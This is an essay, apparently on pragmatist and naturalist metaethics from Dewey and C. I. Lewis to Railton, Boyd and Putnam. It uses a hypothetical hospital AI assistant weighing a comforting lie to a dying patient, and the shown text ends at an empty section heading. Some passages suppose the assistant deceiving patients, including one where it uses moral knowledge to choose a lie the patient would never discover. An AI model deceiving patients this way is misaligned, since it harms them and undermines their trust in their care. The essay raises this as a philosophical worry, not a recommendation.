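The encyclopedia gives the example of a walker who comes to a deep ditch on her way to a lake. She looks for a log to lay across it, but the only one long enough is narrow at one end, and she has poor balance and could be badly hurt if she fell. There is also a hungry-looking bear on the other side. She no longer wants to go to the lake. She was trying to learn how to reach her goal, and what she learned about the means and the consequences gave her a reason to drop it.

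One could object that she had a deeper end all along, to avoid injury, and that it never changed. Dewey conceded that judgment always reaches a limit in "the brute act of holding something dear", but he denied that the same things must always mark the limit. In ten years' time, the walker might notice that her fear of falling has kept her indoors, and begin to question that fear too. As in Quine's view of beliefs, she can question any of her likings at some time, but not all of them at once.

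People also don't always start with fixed weights for the things they care about. A man who usually buys cheap, hard-wearing suits may need one for a job interview. He has to decide how much style matters for this purpose, and his old habits may be a poor guide. Dewey thought the man sets these weights while deliberating, and may end up caring more about style than before.

Dewey wanted people to treat moral rules in the same way. He wrote that a moral law, like a law in physics, describes how to respond when certain conditions arise, and is "not something to swear by and stick to at all hazards". He thought people should judge it by what happens when they follow it. "Do not deceive patients" would then be a hypothesis that a hospital could keep or revise in light of experience.

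Brand Blanshard, a former pupil of Dewey's, doubted that this covers all moral questions. In *Instrumentalism* he pointed out that Dewey tied every moral problem to something the thinker has to do next. But people wonder whether Brutus was right to kill Caesar, or whether strikers they read about in the newspaper are justified, even when they have nothing to do about either. Dewey could answer that a verdict on Brutus affects how we treat the next assassin. That is true, but most people who ask about Brutus think their question is about what he did.

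Blanshard also pointed out that Dewey, in his later work, refused to explain desire by inner feelings and identified it with behavior that anyone could in principle see. If Dewey was right, software that steers toward some outcomes and away from others may already value things, whether or not it feels anything. Lewis's theory makes valuing much harder for software because the theory traces all value back to how experience feels.

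### Lewis on what a prediction is

C. I. Lewis (1883–1964) taught at Harvard, where Quine was one of his students. In *An Analysis of Knowledge and Valuation* (1946), he explained more exactly than Dewey had how experience can test a belief, and then applied that explanation to value.

The basic unit is what Lewis called a *terminating judgment*. Bruce Hunter, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Clarence Irving Lewis*, gives its form as

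(S & A) → E

S is a sensory cue, A is an action as it seems to the agent, and E is a further experience. For example, "if I seem to see a doorknob, and I seem to reach out and grasp it, I will seem to feel something hard and round". The arrow stands for a connection the agent has learned from past experience, and the judgment can be true even if the agent never reaches out. When the agent does reach out, it finds out at once whether the prediction holds this time. One failure refutes the claim that the prediction always holds, but no number of successes proves it.

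"There is a doorknob in front of me" is a *non-terminating judgment*. It implies an indefinitely large number of predictions about what the agent would see, feel and hear if it did various things, so the agent can never finish testing it. Each of these predictions also holds only "in all probability", which Lewis wrote as

(S & A) → (h)E

A few tests can still make the judgment very probable. Suppose an agent thinks there is an even chance that it is looking at a real doorknob and not a painted one. It would feel something hard and round with probability 0.95 if the doorknob is real and 0.05 if it is painted. It reaches out and feels something hard and round. Then

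P(real | E) = (0.95 × 0.5) / (0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.5) = 0.95

A second, independent test that is just as good would raise this to about 0.997. Later tests add less and less, as Lewis observed, but the agent can now rely on many other predictions about the doorknob that it has not tested. (Researchers in reinforcement learning later gave machines predictions of a similar kind, called general value functions.)

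### Value as a capacity

Lewis thought that some experiences feel good or bad, and that a person having one cannot be mistaken about this, just as they cannot be mistaken about seeming to see red. He did not want to call this felt goodness "pleasure" because he thought the word was too narrow. The rest of his account of value follows from treating felt goodness as another thing an agent can predict.

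| Kind of statement | About a physical thing | About value | What experience can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expressive | "I seem to see a doorknob" | "This feels good" | Nothing to test, since it predicts nothing |
| Terminating | "If I reach out, I will feel something hard" | "If I taste that, I will enjoy it" | Acting shows whether the prediction holds |
| Non-terminating | "There is a doorknob here" | "That is good ice cream" | Tests make it more or less probable |

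On this account, only experiences are good for their own sake, and an object's value is its capacity to produce experiences that feel good to the speaker or to others. A painting in a locked vault can have great value while nobody is enjoying it, just as sugar is soluble before it dissolves. "That painting is good" is therefore an ordinary empirical claim, and people can be wrong about it.

The value of a whole life is harder to test. Lewis compared a life to a symphony, whose value is not the sum of the values of its movements. Nobody can experience all of either at one moment, so someone who judges that her life is going well has to rely on memory and expectation, and both can be wrong.

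Lewis's student Roderick Chisholm argued that physical claims don't imply definite predictions. If there is a doorknob in front of me but my fingertips are numb, I may reach out and feel nothing. Lewis replied that the prediction is only probable. A sensation can be probable given the doorknob, and improbable given the doorknob and numb fingers. Hunter thinks this reply is a problem for Lewis, because it seems to concede Quine's point that claims yield predictions only in combination. The problem is at least as bad for value judgments, since someone who has a headache or has just had terrible news may not enjoy a good concert.

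Quine raised a different objection in 1981. He argued that what people enjoy varies so much, from person to person and over time, that "feels good" may not support predictions from one case to the next as "conducts electricity" does. Lewis had already rejected a similar view as absurd, because it would mean that nobody ever has good grounds for trying to improve anyone's life, including their own. His answer seems right for pain relief and food, but it is less convincing for something like learning that one is seriously ill, which some people want very much and others dread.

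### Why Lewis treated right and wrong differently

Near the end of the 1946 book, Lewis wrote that valuation is always a matter of empirical knowledge, but that what is right and just "can never be determined by empirical facts alone".

Lewis had several reasons for separating the good from the right. Almost anything can be good or bad, including the weather, but only decisions and deliberate acts can be right or wrong. Good things attract us, whereas a duty binds us even when we have no desire to fulfill it. Lewis still thought that the good and the right are connected, since right acts ultimately aim at good results. But an agent that knew exactly how good every result would be, and for whom, would not yet know which results it was permitted to pursue. The assistant might know that a lie would spare the patient's relatives a miserable evening but deprive the patient of a week in which she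 would have put her affairs in order. It would still need a principle for deciding whether it may lie to benefit them at her expense.

Lewis proposed a few such principles. One requires consistency, which means not accepting now what one would be unwilling to stand by later. Another requires concern for one's own future as a whole. Under the principle of justice, no rule of action is right unless it is right in every instance, and so for everyone. Lewis thought these principles make explicit a sense of reason and morality that most people have, and that it is pointless to argue for them with someone who lacks that sense. He also held that a sceptic who argues against them already relies on norms of this kind. The principles are not predictions about experience, so no experience could confirm them.

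The American philosopher Morton White argued in 1949 that this forced Lewis to say either that ethical claims are true by meaning or that nobody knows them. Lewis, like Ayer, recognised only empirical knowledge and knowledge of meanings, so if ethical claims are not empirical, he had no other option. White found both options unacceptable.

Sánchez García (2017), in *A review of Morton White's criticisms concerning Clarence Irving Lewis' theory*, replies that White overlooked the word "alone". On her reading, moral judgments have empirical content because they start out as our best-supported judgments of value. We then decide to use some of them as rules, which from then on define what we mean by acting rightly, though we can change them if they serve us badly. This may well rescue Lewis from White's dilemma, but it is not enough for an agent that trusts only predictions it can check. Such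 an agent can check that honesty usually has good results, but it has no similar check on the decision to make honesty binding, since another agent could see the same results and decide differently.

Lewis admitted that his ethics had defects. In a letter to White, he suggested repairing them with an idea from Charles Peirce, an earlier pragmatist, who identified the highest good with the process by which the universe becomes more orderly. White (1999), in *Peirce’s Summum Bonum and the Ethical Views of C. I. Lewis*, answered that only observation could show whether the universe is becoming more orderly, so Lewis could not define duty by that process and also hold that empirical facts alone never determine duty.

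### Desired and desirable

Dewey had not separated the right from the empirical in this way, so White made a different complaint against him. People desire many things they ought not to, and White asked how any discovery about desires could then show that something is desirable.

Dewey had seen the gap himself. In *The Construction of Good* he wrote that the fact that someone desires a thing "only raises the question of its desirability; it does not settle it". He proposed that a thing is desirable if we would still desire it after looking into what produces it and what it leads to. By this test, ordinary ice cream is not desirable for the lactose-intolerant woman, even though she desires it.

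This does not fully answer White. According to Sinclair (2014), in *Dewey and White on Value, Obligation, and Practical Judgment*, White's charge was that Dewey could not define moral judgments empirically and also preserve their status as obligations, not that Dewey was trying to deduce an "ought" from an "is". Dewey's comparison with "edible" illustrates the problem, since anyone can confirm by experiment that snails are edible, but nobody is obliged to eat them. So a version of Moore's open question, now about obligation, remains even after careful inquiry into what people desire.

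Dewey's best reply is that a value judgment is part of deciding what to do. He called it "a claim on future action". Once the woman has found that ordinary ice cream hurts her, that the substitute tastes as good and that she would much rather avoid the pain, she needs no further "ought" to change brands. This is persuasive as long as the person who judges also bears the consequences. The assistant, however, may correctly predict that the patient will suffer from the lie, tell it anyway and find nothing to regret in the results.

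But Dewey did not rely only on the agent's regrets. Sinclair argues that White was wrong to present Dewey's view as a failed theory of obligation. Dewey refused to define the right as whatever promotes the good. He thought obligations arise from the claims people make on one another and from their need for principles everyone can accept. The patient's demand for the truth is such a claim, and it exists whether or not the assistant cares about it.

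A checking agent can observe who makes which claims and which principles people keep accepting, but it also has to decide which claims are reasonable. Dewey recognised that some complaints are unreasonable and that some disapproval comes from dogmatism, but he thought we could test whether a particular complaint or disapproval was of this kind.

### Whose valuing counts, and by what standard

Suppose a hospital orderly predicts that he will enjoy frightening patients. He tries it and enjoys it, and he still enjoys it after thinking about the consequences. If the "someone" in "someone would value C" refers only to him, his judgment has passed every test.

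Philosophers have often objected that Dewey's theory needs a final standard from outside it. Without one, they argue, we must either keep justifying each value by another endlessly or accept whatever people happen to want. Dewey replied that we can correct particular values without a final one, just as scientists check theories without comparing them with absolute truth.

Dewey would also have denied that the orderly has finished his inquiry, because the orderly has used only one of Dewey's three separate sources of moral evidence. These are a person's own considered desires, the claims of other people, and the approval and disapproval of onlookers. The patients' complaints count against what the orderly does, and so does the kind of person he is becoming.

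This describes well how decent people think, but the orderly did not learn that complaints are evidence by ignoring them and disliking the result. He may lose his job for ignoring them, but a worse hospital might promote him. A defender of Dewey can fairly say that science also begins by trusting some evidence, such as eyesight. But we usually discover errors of eyesight when we reach for something and miss. Someone who gives no weight to other people's complaints may never get a similar correction, particularly if he has power over them. Dewey was aware of this danger. He observed that people with authority easily come to think that whatever they want is right, and he valued democracy partly because it makes them listen to everyone else.

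Lewis said that to work out the value of something for several people, we should assess their experiences as if they all belonged to one person. John Rawls objected in 1971 that this confuses being impersonal with being impartial. A woman may sensibly put up with a bad week for the sake of ten pleasant evenings of her own. But if the patient has the bad week and ten relatives have one pleasant evening each, it may be unfair to her even if the total is the same. Lewis could partly agree, since he kept justice apart from valuation. In that case, adding up the experiences does not tell the assistant what it owes the patient.

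### What the assistant can test

On either theory, much of what the staff might say for or against the comforting lie can be tested. The assistant can predict that if the patient asks about her result and it tells her the truth gently, she will be distressed tonight but glad in a month that she knows. By checking such predictions over many patients, it can learn whether honest news is probably good or bad for patients like her. It has to infer how they feel from what they say and do, as a nurse does.

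Evidence can also count against its aims. Suppose it began by trying to secure her a good night's sleep. Many patients then tell it that they slept well after a false report but would have given up that sleep for another week of talking openly with their children. This is evidence that sleep was the wrong aim, at least for people who care about such things as much as she does.

Deception is harder to test than ice cream, because a patient who never learns of the lie cannot say whether she minds it. For Lewis, her peaceful evening is good while it lasts and counts in favor of the lie. The assistant could ask patients who found out that someone had lied to them, but they may not be typical, because in their cases the lie failed. It could learn more by deceiving half the ward and comparing them with the other half, but then it would be deceiving people to find out whether deceiving them is wrong.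 Asking patients in advance what they would want to know is probably better, although people often misjudge how they will feel about bad news.

Dewey emphasised that experience reshapes what we like, so a practice can also change the people who are supposed to judge it. On a ward where the staff always soften bad news, patients may come to prefer softened news, and the prediction that they will value it may come true partly because the practice changed their preferences. The assistant could check for this by comparing them with patients on a franker ward, but it would then have to decide whose preferences to trust.

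The assistant can test "It would be wrong to deceive her" only if it accepts a further assumption. If it follows Dewey, it can treat the claim as a hypothesis and her complaints and other people's disapproval as evidence for it, but it must already accept that these count as evidence. If it follows Lewis, it needs his principle of justice as well as its forecasts. It could then check nearly everything else that bears on the lie, including what she would lose by hearing the truth and what she would do with the time, but nothing that happened on the ward would confirm the principle.

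## Moral facts as causes that observation could detect, 1977 to the present

### Harman's cat and the proton

If wrongness itself made things happen, the agent could learn about it from its effects, as physicists learned about electrons. Since the 1980s several philosophers have argued that moral facts do have effects, most of them in reply to a challenge from the American philosopher Gilbert Harman.

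In *Ethics and observation*, the opening chapter of *The Nature of Morality*, Harman (1977) asked readers to imagine turning a corner and finding young hoodlums setting fire to a cat. Readers would see that this was wrong without having to work it out. Harman was willing to call this an observation, since all observation draws on what the observer already believes. Nobody could see children burning a cat without knowing a good deal about children, cats and fire.

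He then described a physicist who sees a vapor trail in a cloud chamber, a device that makes the paths of particles visible, and thinks "There goes a proton". Her training partly explains this thought, but it is also reasonable to suppose that a proton crossed the chamber and caused the trail. To explain why you thought the children were doing wrong, we seem to need only what they did and how you were brought up. Harman thought that even if they burned the cat "because it is wrong", what moved them was their belief that it was wrong.

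Probabilities make the challenge more precise. Let J be your judgment that the act was wrong, N the non-moral facts about what the children did, U your upbringing, and W the claim that the act really was wrong. Harman's suggestion is roughly that

P(J | N, U, W) = P(J | N, U)

Anyone who already knows N and U therefore gets no further evidence for W from your judgment. Likewise, once we know about the trail, the proton adds nothing to the explanation of the physicist's thought. But the proton explains the trail, while the wrongness of burning a cat does not seem to explain why anyone burned it.

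Harman left open whether there are moral facts. Facts about the average American citizen never explain what we observe of any particular American, yet we have evidence for them because we can define them in terms of facts about individuals. He thought moral facts might likewise consist of facts about people's interests, roles and functions, although nobody had a precise definition. But he saw no use for moral facts in explanations comparable to our use of colors. We can't define colors precisely in physical terms either, but we constantly use them to explain what we see, as when we say that a thing looks green because it is yellow and the light is blue.

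### What would have happened otherwise

Nicholas Sturgeon replied in 1985 that we use moral facts in explanations all the time. Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2022* (2022) includes one of his examples, about the naval officer Selim Woodworth. In 1847 Woodworth was in charge of relief for the Donner Party, a group of settlers starving in the snow of the Sierra Nevada, and he did very little. The historian Bernard DeVoto explained this by saying that Woodworth was no damned good.

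Sturgeon also proposed a test, which MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics* (2009) sets out. If an assumption is irrelevant to explaining a fact, that fact would have held even if the assumption had been false. The test here is whether you would still have judged that the children were doing wrong if they had not been. For the act not to be wrong, something else about it would have to be different, because two acts cannot differ only in being right or wrong, a principle philosophers call *supervenience*. Perhaps the children would have been washing the cat, and then you would not have condemned them. The wrongness therefore passes the test. It would fail if the observer hated children and condemned whatever they did, so whether it passes is partly an empirical matter.

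Harman might have wanted a different comparison, in which the children do exactly the same thing but it is somehow not wrong. You would still condemn them. Sturgeon answered that the same problem arises for the physicist. If we keep the trail and her training but remove the proton, she still thinks she has seen one. We ignore that possibility because we trust her background physics, and Sturgeon thought we could likewise trust our background belief that pointless cruelty is wrong.

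This reply works well against someone who accepts physics and doubts only ethics, but it is much less help to an agent choosing between moral theories. Suppose an assistant believes that the only wrong a patient or nurse can commit is to disobey a doctor, and it condemns a nurse for disobeying. Its theory passes the test too, because if she had not disobeyed, she would have done no wrong by its standard and it would not have condemned her.

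In 1986, Harman replied that someone could accept all of Sturgeon's claims about what would have happened if the moral facts had been different, yet still believe that moral facts never cause anything. Moral facts could depend on natural facts as a car's shadow depends on the car, without pushing anything along the road. Harman wanted a believable account of how an act's wrongness affects the mind of the person who condemns it.

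Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare illustrate a related objection. Charles believes that Alice is good because she kept her word when it was hard. If her keeping her word already explains his belief, her goodness seems to add nothing to the explanation. *Just No Damned Good* generalises the objection to say that whenever a moral property is supposed to explain something, the natural facts it depends on explain it equally well.

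Taken strictly, this would also count against chemistry, because chemists explain things by bonding even though facts about atoms underlie every fact about bonding. Geoffrey Sayre-McCord suggested in 1988 what moral properties would have to do to earn a similar place in explanations. He argued that some real regularities, such as honesty's tendency to produce trust, cannot be identified without moral terms. One honest person returns a wallet, another admits to a botched operation, and a third tells a friend that her novel is dull. Someone who described only the movements and sounds would miss what these acts have in common and why trust follows.

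The assistant could check that honest staff earn more trust. But a swindler could confirm the same pattern and still regard honesty as a weakness. Sayre-McCord himself held that moral properties must justify actions as well as explain events.

### Lonnie's upset stomach

In *Moral Realism*, Peter Railton (1986) proposed which natural facts are moral facts and how they affect us, which was the account Harman's opponents most needed. He began with what is good for one person before turning to morality.

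Like Dewey, Railton distinguished a person's good from what the person happens to want. He compared an actual person, A, with A+, who is A with perfect reasoning, a perfect imagination and complete, vivid knowledge of A's body, mind and circumstances. Railton asked what A+ would want A to want if A+ were about to be in A's position, not what A+ would want for himself. On his account, something is good for A if and only if it would satisfy one of the interests that A+ would identify in this way.

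Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveler who feels ill in a foreign country and longs for a glass of milk. He is dehydrated but doesn't know it, and milk would make him worse because it is hard to digest. Lonnie-Plus, the fully informed version of Lonnie, would want Lonnie to want clear fluids.

Clear fluids are good for Lonnie because of facts about his body and situation, not because Lonnie-Plus would want him to have them. Those same facts explain what Lonnie-Plus would want. This greatly helps an agent that trusts only what it can check, because any competent nurse can test for dehydration, even though nobody can interview a fully informed person.

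These facts can also change what Lonnie wants. He drinks the milk and feels worse. Later he sees a 7-Up sign, drinks several bottles because the taste is familiar, and wakes the next morning feeling much better. After a few more trips he comes to want clear drinks when he is ill, and perhaps to dislike milk, without learning about dehydration. Railton called this the *wants/interests mechanism*. It meets Harman's demand for a causal route, at least for this kind of value, because Lonnie's interests shape his desires through the results of acting on those desires.

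Railton drew several predictions from the mechanism. People should usually judge their own interests better than outsiders do, and improve with experience. People with similar lives should tend to value similar things. Agreement should be greatest where people are most alike and where trial and error works well.

The assistant could test the theory on pain relief. Patients who have been through the same treatment four times should choose the drug that suits them more often than patients facing it for the first time. If they don't, that would count against the mechanism. But Railton allowed that the feedback may fail for a lifetime and that cultures can teach people to want what harms them, so a defender could explain away almost any result. To make the test fair, the assistant has to specify in advance the cases in which feedback is quick and clear. It also has to measure how well a drug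 suits a patient without relying on her growing fondness for it, which addiction could also produce.

### Discontent as evidence of injustice

Railton begins his step from a person's good to moral rightness by comparing societies to roofs, since he thought both could fall short of a standard. If someone asks why a roof collapsed, the answer may be that the rafters ought to have been thicker for such heavy snow. This "ought" helps explain the collapse because roofs that fall short of a certain standard tend to fall down.

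For Railton, what is morally right is what would be rational if everyone's interests counted equally and everyone affected were fully and vividly informed. He argued that a society creates a potential for unrest when it gives a group's interests too little weight, even if everyone, including the group's members, believes the society is just. Morale may fall and people may stop cooperating long before anyone complains of injustice. If the group can organise, it will press for its interests to be given more weight, and the society's norms may shift in that direction.

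Railton cited movements for voting rights, religious freedom and collective bargaining. He also expected societies to adopt rules against theft, aggression and promise-breaking early, because almost anyone can commit these wrongs or suffer from them. He expected rules about slavery, caste and the position of women to be corrected much later, because those who benefit from the existing arrangements have most of the power.

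He did not claim that history always improves. Slavery on New World plantations appeared late in history and lasted for centuries, and he thought that in some conditions the long-run trend would be toward more exclusion. Allowing for such cases makes the theory more believable but also harder to refute.

An assistant could still derive predictions from Railton's mechanism. Suppose one ward routinely deceives its patients about their results and a similar ward does not. If the practice gives the patients' interests too little weight, the assistant should expect more distrust on the first ward, more patients questioning the cleaners about their own cases, and more patients discharging themselves. These signs should be stronger where patients can talk to one another. If many such comparisons showed no difference, even among patients who knew about the deception and were free to object, that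 would be evidence against Railton's mechanism or against the claim that the practice neglects their interests.

However, discontent depends on power as well as on injustice. Railton noted that children and future generations cannot organise, and he thought they gain protection only when other people come to identify with them. People who lose an unfair privilege may also protest loudly. A rival theory could hold that each group's interests count in proportion to its ability to cause trouble. This theory would predict much of the same history and would more easily explain why slavery lasted. The unrest does not show that its standard is wrong, though most people would call it a theory of bargaining rather than of right and wrong.

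Railton admitted that his historical evidence was too coarse to rule out close competitors of his own view. He also proposed his accounts of "good" and "right" as reforms to the words' meanings, to be judged partly by whether they let us form useful theories. Someone can understand him and still ask whether the practice he calls right is really right, as Moore would have expected.

### Boyd's comparison with health

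Richard Boyd (1988), in *How to Be a Moral Realist*, thought that moral goodness might be a real property even without a neat definition. His model was health. A healthy person usually has good digestion, steady breathing, strength and resistance to infection. These tend to occur together because each helps maintain the others and because the same bodily processes support several of them. A person who has some but lacks others may be neither definitely healthy nor definitely unhealthy. Doctors can still discover surprising facts about health and use it to explain why one patient recovered and another did not.

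Boyd called this a *homeostatic property cluster*, borrowing the biologists' word for processes that keep a body stable. He thought biological species were also clusters of this kind. We have to investigate to find out which properties belong to a cluster, and a definition that forced every borderline case in or out would make the science worse.

Boyd proposed that the moral cluster consists of things that satisfy important human needs, including physical health, love and friendship, cooperation, control over one's own life, and the enjoyment of art and knowledge. He thought that in favorable conditions these goods support one another, and that mutual respect, education and political democracy help to keep them in balance. On his account, an act or policy is good to the extent that it promotes these goods or strengthens whatever keeps them together. Adams (2003) explains in *Anticonsequentialism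 and Transcendence* that Boyd thought the causal roles of such properties were too complex for a definition that reduces them to something simpler.

People learn about this cluster partly from what amount to social experiments. Boyd argued that nobody could have understood what democracy does for human life before the first limited democracies existed. An agent that checks predictions should therefore expect honest wards to do better in several ways at once. Patients who hear the truth should have more say over their treatment, which should tend to improve their relations with their families and their trust in the staff. If these goods regularly conflicted, so that patients gained control over their lives only by losing their friends, there would be no single cluster for the word "good" to refer to.

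Finding a cluster would not be enough to identify goodness, though, because fear, secrecy and cruelty may also sustain one another in a badly run institution. Boyd's cluster differs in that it consists of things people need, and the assistant has to treat that difference as morally important before it can call the cluster goodness. Boyd acknowledged needing such a starting point. He held that moral inquiry, like science, can improve beliefs through observation only if some of its initial beliefs are roughly true in relevant ways.

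### Moral Twin Earth

Boyd also had to explain how the word "good" comes to refer to this cluster. He answered that a word refers to whatever property regulates its use, meaning that causes in the world tend to bring what people say with the word closer to the truth about that property. On this view, "water" referred to H2O long before chemistry, because people were drinking H2O and correcting their beliefs about it.

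In the 1970s Hilary Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, where a liquid that looks and tastes like water has a different chemical composition. Most philosophers agree that the inhabitants' word "water" refers to their liquid, not ours. An inhabitant who says "water is not H2O" is therefore not contradicting our chemists.

In the early 1990s Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons adapted the Twin Earth story for ethics. People on *Moral Twin Earth* use "right" and "wrong" much as we do, to decide how to act and to criticise one another. Suppose that a property concerned with good consequences regulates our use of these words, while a property concerned with obeying certain rules regulates theirs, because they feel guilt more readily than we do and sympathy less readily. One of our doctors says that a kind lie to a dying patient is not wrong, and a doctor from Moral Twin Earth says that it is. On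 Boyd's theory both may be right, because they are talking about different properties. Horgan and Timmons thought it obvious that the doctors disagree, and concluded that moral words do not get their meaning the way "water" does.

In this case, two groups of checking agents could each spend centuries improving their knowledge of "wrongness" without either discovering a mistake, but if they worked on the same ward, they would still have to decide what to tell the patient.

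Some naturalists accept that the two groups mean different things. Timothy Williamson took this position in 2025 against a similar example from Sharon Street. *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026) supports him and points out that Boyd had already taken the same position in 1988. Each group may be stating facts that do not depend on anyone's opinion, even if the groups are not contradicting each other. This protects the claim that moral facts are real, but it leaves the doctors without a shared question that those facts could settle.

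David Plunkett and Timothy Sundell argued in 2013 that people can disagree while using a word in different senses, because they may be disputing how to use it. The doctors could be arguing over which property to call "wrong", which matters because people avoid what they call wrong. Many moral arguments seem to fit this description. But if each side has described its own property correctly, measuring the properties further will not settle which one deserves the label. Janice Dowell has questioned the intuition itself, because knowing how to use our own word "wrong" may not qualify us to say what an imaginary people mean by theirs.

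David Brink has proposed a different account of what fixes the reference of moral words. On his account, they refer to whatever properties people need in order to justify characters, actions and institutions to one another. The two doctors might then be talking about the same thing, since both groups use "wrong" for that purpose. *Against and For Ethical Naturalism* (2022) objects that this commits Brink to an anti-realist view of truth. His proposal also works only if the same properties would serve both groups, and people who feel mostly guilt may accept quite different justifications from people who feel mostly sympathy.

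### Can anyone be fully informed?

Railton noticed a different problem with his own theory, which is that giving someone the complete information A+ has might change the very desires he wanted to measure. He also recognised that his account might work only if the order in which A+ learns things makes no difference, which he called "a big 'if'".

David Sobel argued in 1994 that A+ may be impossible. To compare the lives open to her, A+ would have to know what each is like from the inside, but some lives depend on ignorance of the others. For example, a person who has lived in a modern city cannot then experience Amish life the way someone who has never known anything else does. A+ might live each life in turn and forget it before the next, but she would then have to recover all those memories at once and weigh them fairly. It is unclear what would make one way of doing this correct.

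In 1995, Connie Rosati doubted that A+, even if she could exist, would have the right to advise A. Having learned what so many lives are like, A+ would have a different character from A's. She might find A's attachments boring or pitiable, so her advice might be excellent for someone else but not for A.

Railton can reply that the facts about A determine A's interests and that A+ only illustrates those interests. This reply works for dehydration, because we can find out in other ways what dehydration does to people. It works less well for choosing a career or deciding whether to have children, where we have little idea which facts matter until we know how an informed person would judge them.

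The American philosopher L. A. Paul raised a related difficulty in her 2014 book *Transformative Experience*. Some experiences, such as tasting durian, a strong-smelling fruit, for the first time, teach people things they could not have learned in any other way. Some also change what people care about. Having a first child usually does both. Paul argued that prospective parents cannot know what having a child will be like for them, so they cannot assign it a value and compare it with not having one. Other parents can tell them how people like them tend to feel, but not how they themselves will feel, and parenthood has already changed those parents' preferences.

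Learning that one is dying may be an experience of this kind. Lonnie's desires improved because he fell ill abroad many times, but nobody hears for the first time that she is dying more than once. The assistant can collect reports from hundreds of other patients and forecast fairly well how satisfied this patient will say she is afterwards. Such forecasts are useful, and Paul's argument doesn't show otherwise. But suppose that the patient now values hope above everything, and that after hearing the truth she would value candor above everything. A correct forecast of both attitudes does not tell the assistant which one should decide whether it speaks. (Paul's own suggestion is that people facing such choices should ask whether they want to discover who they will become, and this patient could answer that question only if she knew that there was some news to hear.)

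### Why a detected property should guide action

Suppose that all these problems have answers and that the assistant can measure rightness, in Railton's sense, as reliably as a nurse measures blood pressure. Hume described a "sensible knave" who breaks his word whenever he gains by it, and Railton imagined the knave admitting that his attitude is unjust and then asking "But what is that to me?" Railton thought the knave had made no mistake about justice and need not be irrational.

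Railton therefore gave up the claim that moral facts give every rational agent a reason to act, but he held that they still apply to everyone. If two of a man's beliefs about distant acquaintances contradict each other, that is a logical error even if he has no good reason to spend an afternoon looking for it. Similarly, it can be true that the knave ought to keep his word even if doing so would get him nothing he wants. Most people do have reasons to be moral, because they care about others or about being able to justify what they do. Railton wanted societies to arrange things so that moral conduct would more often serve people's actual ends.

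Boyd, too, held that moral knowledge motivates people through their psychology, especially their sympathy. In *Function, Fitness, Flourishing*, Bloomfield (2023) looks for closer connections between morality and biology, which most naturalists since Moore have avoided. These connections may help explain why human beings usually care about what is good for themselves and for one another. An artificial assistant has no such biology, and would care only if its designers or its training had made it care.

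Without that concern, accurate moral beliefs could make the assistant more dangerous. Railton's knave uses the difference between people who are just and people who merely seem so to plan his schemes. An assistant that knew which lies would wrong the patient, and which she would be likely to discover, could use that knowledge to choose a lie she would never find out about.

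## The norms that checking a prediction relies on, 1946 to the present

### What a failed prediction leaves open

Several philosophers have argued that nobody can check a prediction without already relying on norms. If they are right, an agent that trusts only predictions it can check relies on norms from the start, even though it seems to begin with only predictions and to need a way to get from them to norms.

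Suppose the assistant believes that patients sleep well after a false report. It predicts that this patient will be asleep by midnight, and at midnight she is awake. It could become less confident in its belief, ignore what it saw, or decide that tonight doesn't count. Most people would call the last two responses unreasonable, and that judgment relies on the epistemic norm that beliefs ought to change in response to evidence. The assistant can't check this norm the way it checked its prediction, because observations could support the norm only if the assistant already let observations change its beliefs.

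Checking predictions also can't settle which theory to accept when two theories predict the same things. Putnam pointed out in *Beyond the Fact-Value Dichotomy* that physicists accepted Einstein's theory of gravitation over a rival by A. N. Whitehead because Einstein's seemed simpler, fifty years before anyone thought of an experiment to decide between them.

Putnam (1981), in *Reason, Truth and History*, imagined a more extreme case in which most Australians, under the influence of the Guru of Sydney, believe that we are all brains in vats and that the world we seem to see is a shared hallucination. They build bridges that stay up, and they expect the same experiences as everyone else, so no failed prediction will correct them. Putnam objected instead that their theory includes objects outside the vats that explain nothing, and that it leaves no way for the Guru to have found out that it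 is true. These objections use simplicity and coherence as standards. Putnam counted both as values, since to call a theory simple and coherent is often to say that people ought to accept it.

It is easy to slide between three conclusions that someone might draw from all this:

- The checking rule refutes itself.
- A checking agent already has normative beliefs.
- A checking agent behaves as epistemic norms require, whether or not it believes them.

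### Whether the rule refutes itself

Putnam thought that the positivists' doctrine refuted itself. Their criterion of factual meaning, he pointed out, does not help predict anything, even when combined with scientific laws and mathematics, so it fails its own test. This objection is separate from the logical flaws that had already defeated Ayer's versions of the criterion, and a better formula would not have answered it.

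Some positivists answered that the verification principle was a proposal, and so neither true nor false. Carnap compared choosing a framework for science with choosing an engine for an airplane, and recommended tolerance toward other people's choices. Putnam objected that in recommending tolerance Carnap assumed there is no fact about which choice is correct, and that this assumption restates the verification principle.

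Hans Reichenbach, another empiricist, defended the principle by arguing that it preserves every difference in meaning that matters to behavior. The belief that cats are divine seems to be a counterexample, because it predicts nothing and yet changes what people do. Reichenbach proposed replacing it with "cats inspire awe in cat-worshippers". Putnam replied that a worshipper who accepted the substitute would behave differently. Similarly, an assistant on the ward that replaced "it would be wrong to deceive her" with "she will object if she finds out" might stop being honest whenever it was sure she wouldn't find out.

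The checking rule is in a better position than the positivists' principle, since it was a policy from the start. An engineer can build an agent that follows the rule without the agent holding any belief about it. But if the agent believes that it *ought* to accept only what it can test, and the rule covers every claim, including claims about what one ought to do, then the rule excludes that belief. The agent could limit the rule to claims about how things are, but then the rule gives it no reason to reject any "ought" claim, moral or epistemic, for being untestable. Or it could adopt a consistent but much weaker version, that it ought to rely only on what it can test if it wants to avoid errors it can't correct.

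### Lewis on rejecting the norms of thought

C. I. Lewis, whose principle of justice no observation could confirm, thought that the basic norms of thinking needed no confirmation because nobody can coherently reject them. In Dayton's account of the argument, a sceptic who argues that no standard of argument is valid asks us to weigh his reasons, and so treats reasons as binding on us whether we like it or not. Lewis called this a pragmatic contradiction, because the sceptic's statement conflicts with his act of making it. He compared the sceptic to Epimenides, the Cretan who said that all Cretans are liars.

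This argument works only against a sceptic who is willing to argue. It also shows less than Lewis wanted. "I am not speaking" defeats itself whenever anyone says it aloud, yet it is true of most people most of the time. Similarly, even if nobody can argue against the norms of argument, this shows that arguers need them, which is not quite the same as showing that the norms are correct.

Lewis thought that nobody could repudiate the rules of prudence and morality either, but the argument from pragmatic contradiction works best for consistency. Someone who argues that the assistant may deceive patients whenever it likes has to follow the rules of inference while arguing, but can do so without respecting the patients.

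### Thermostats and update rules

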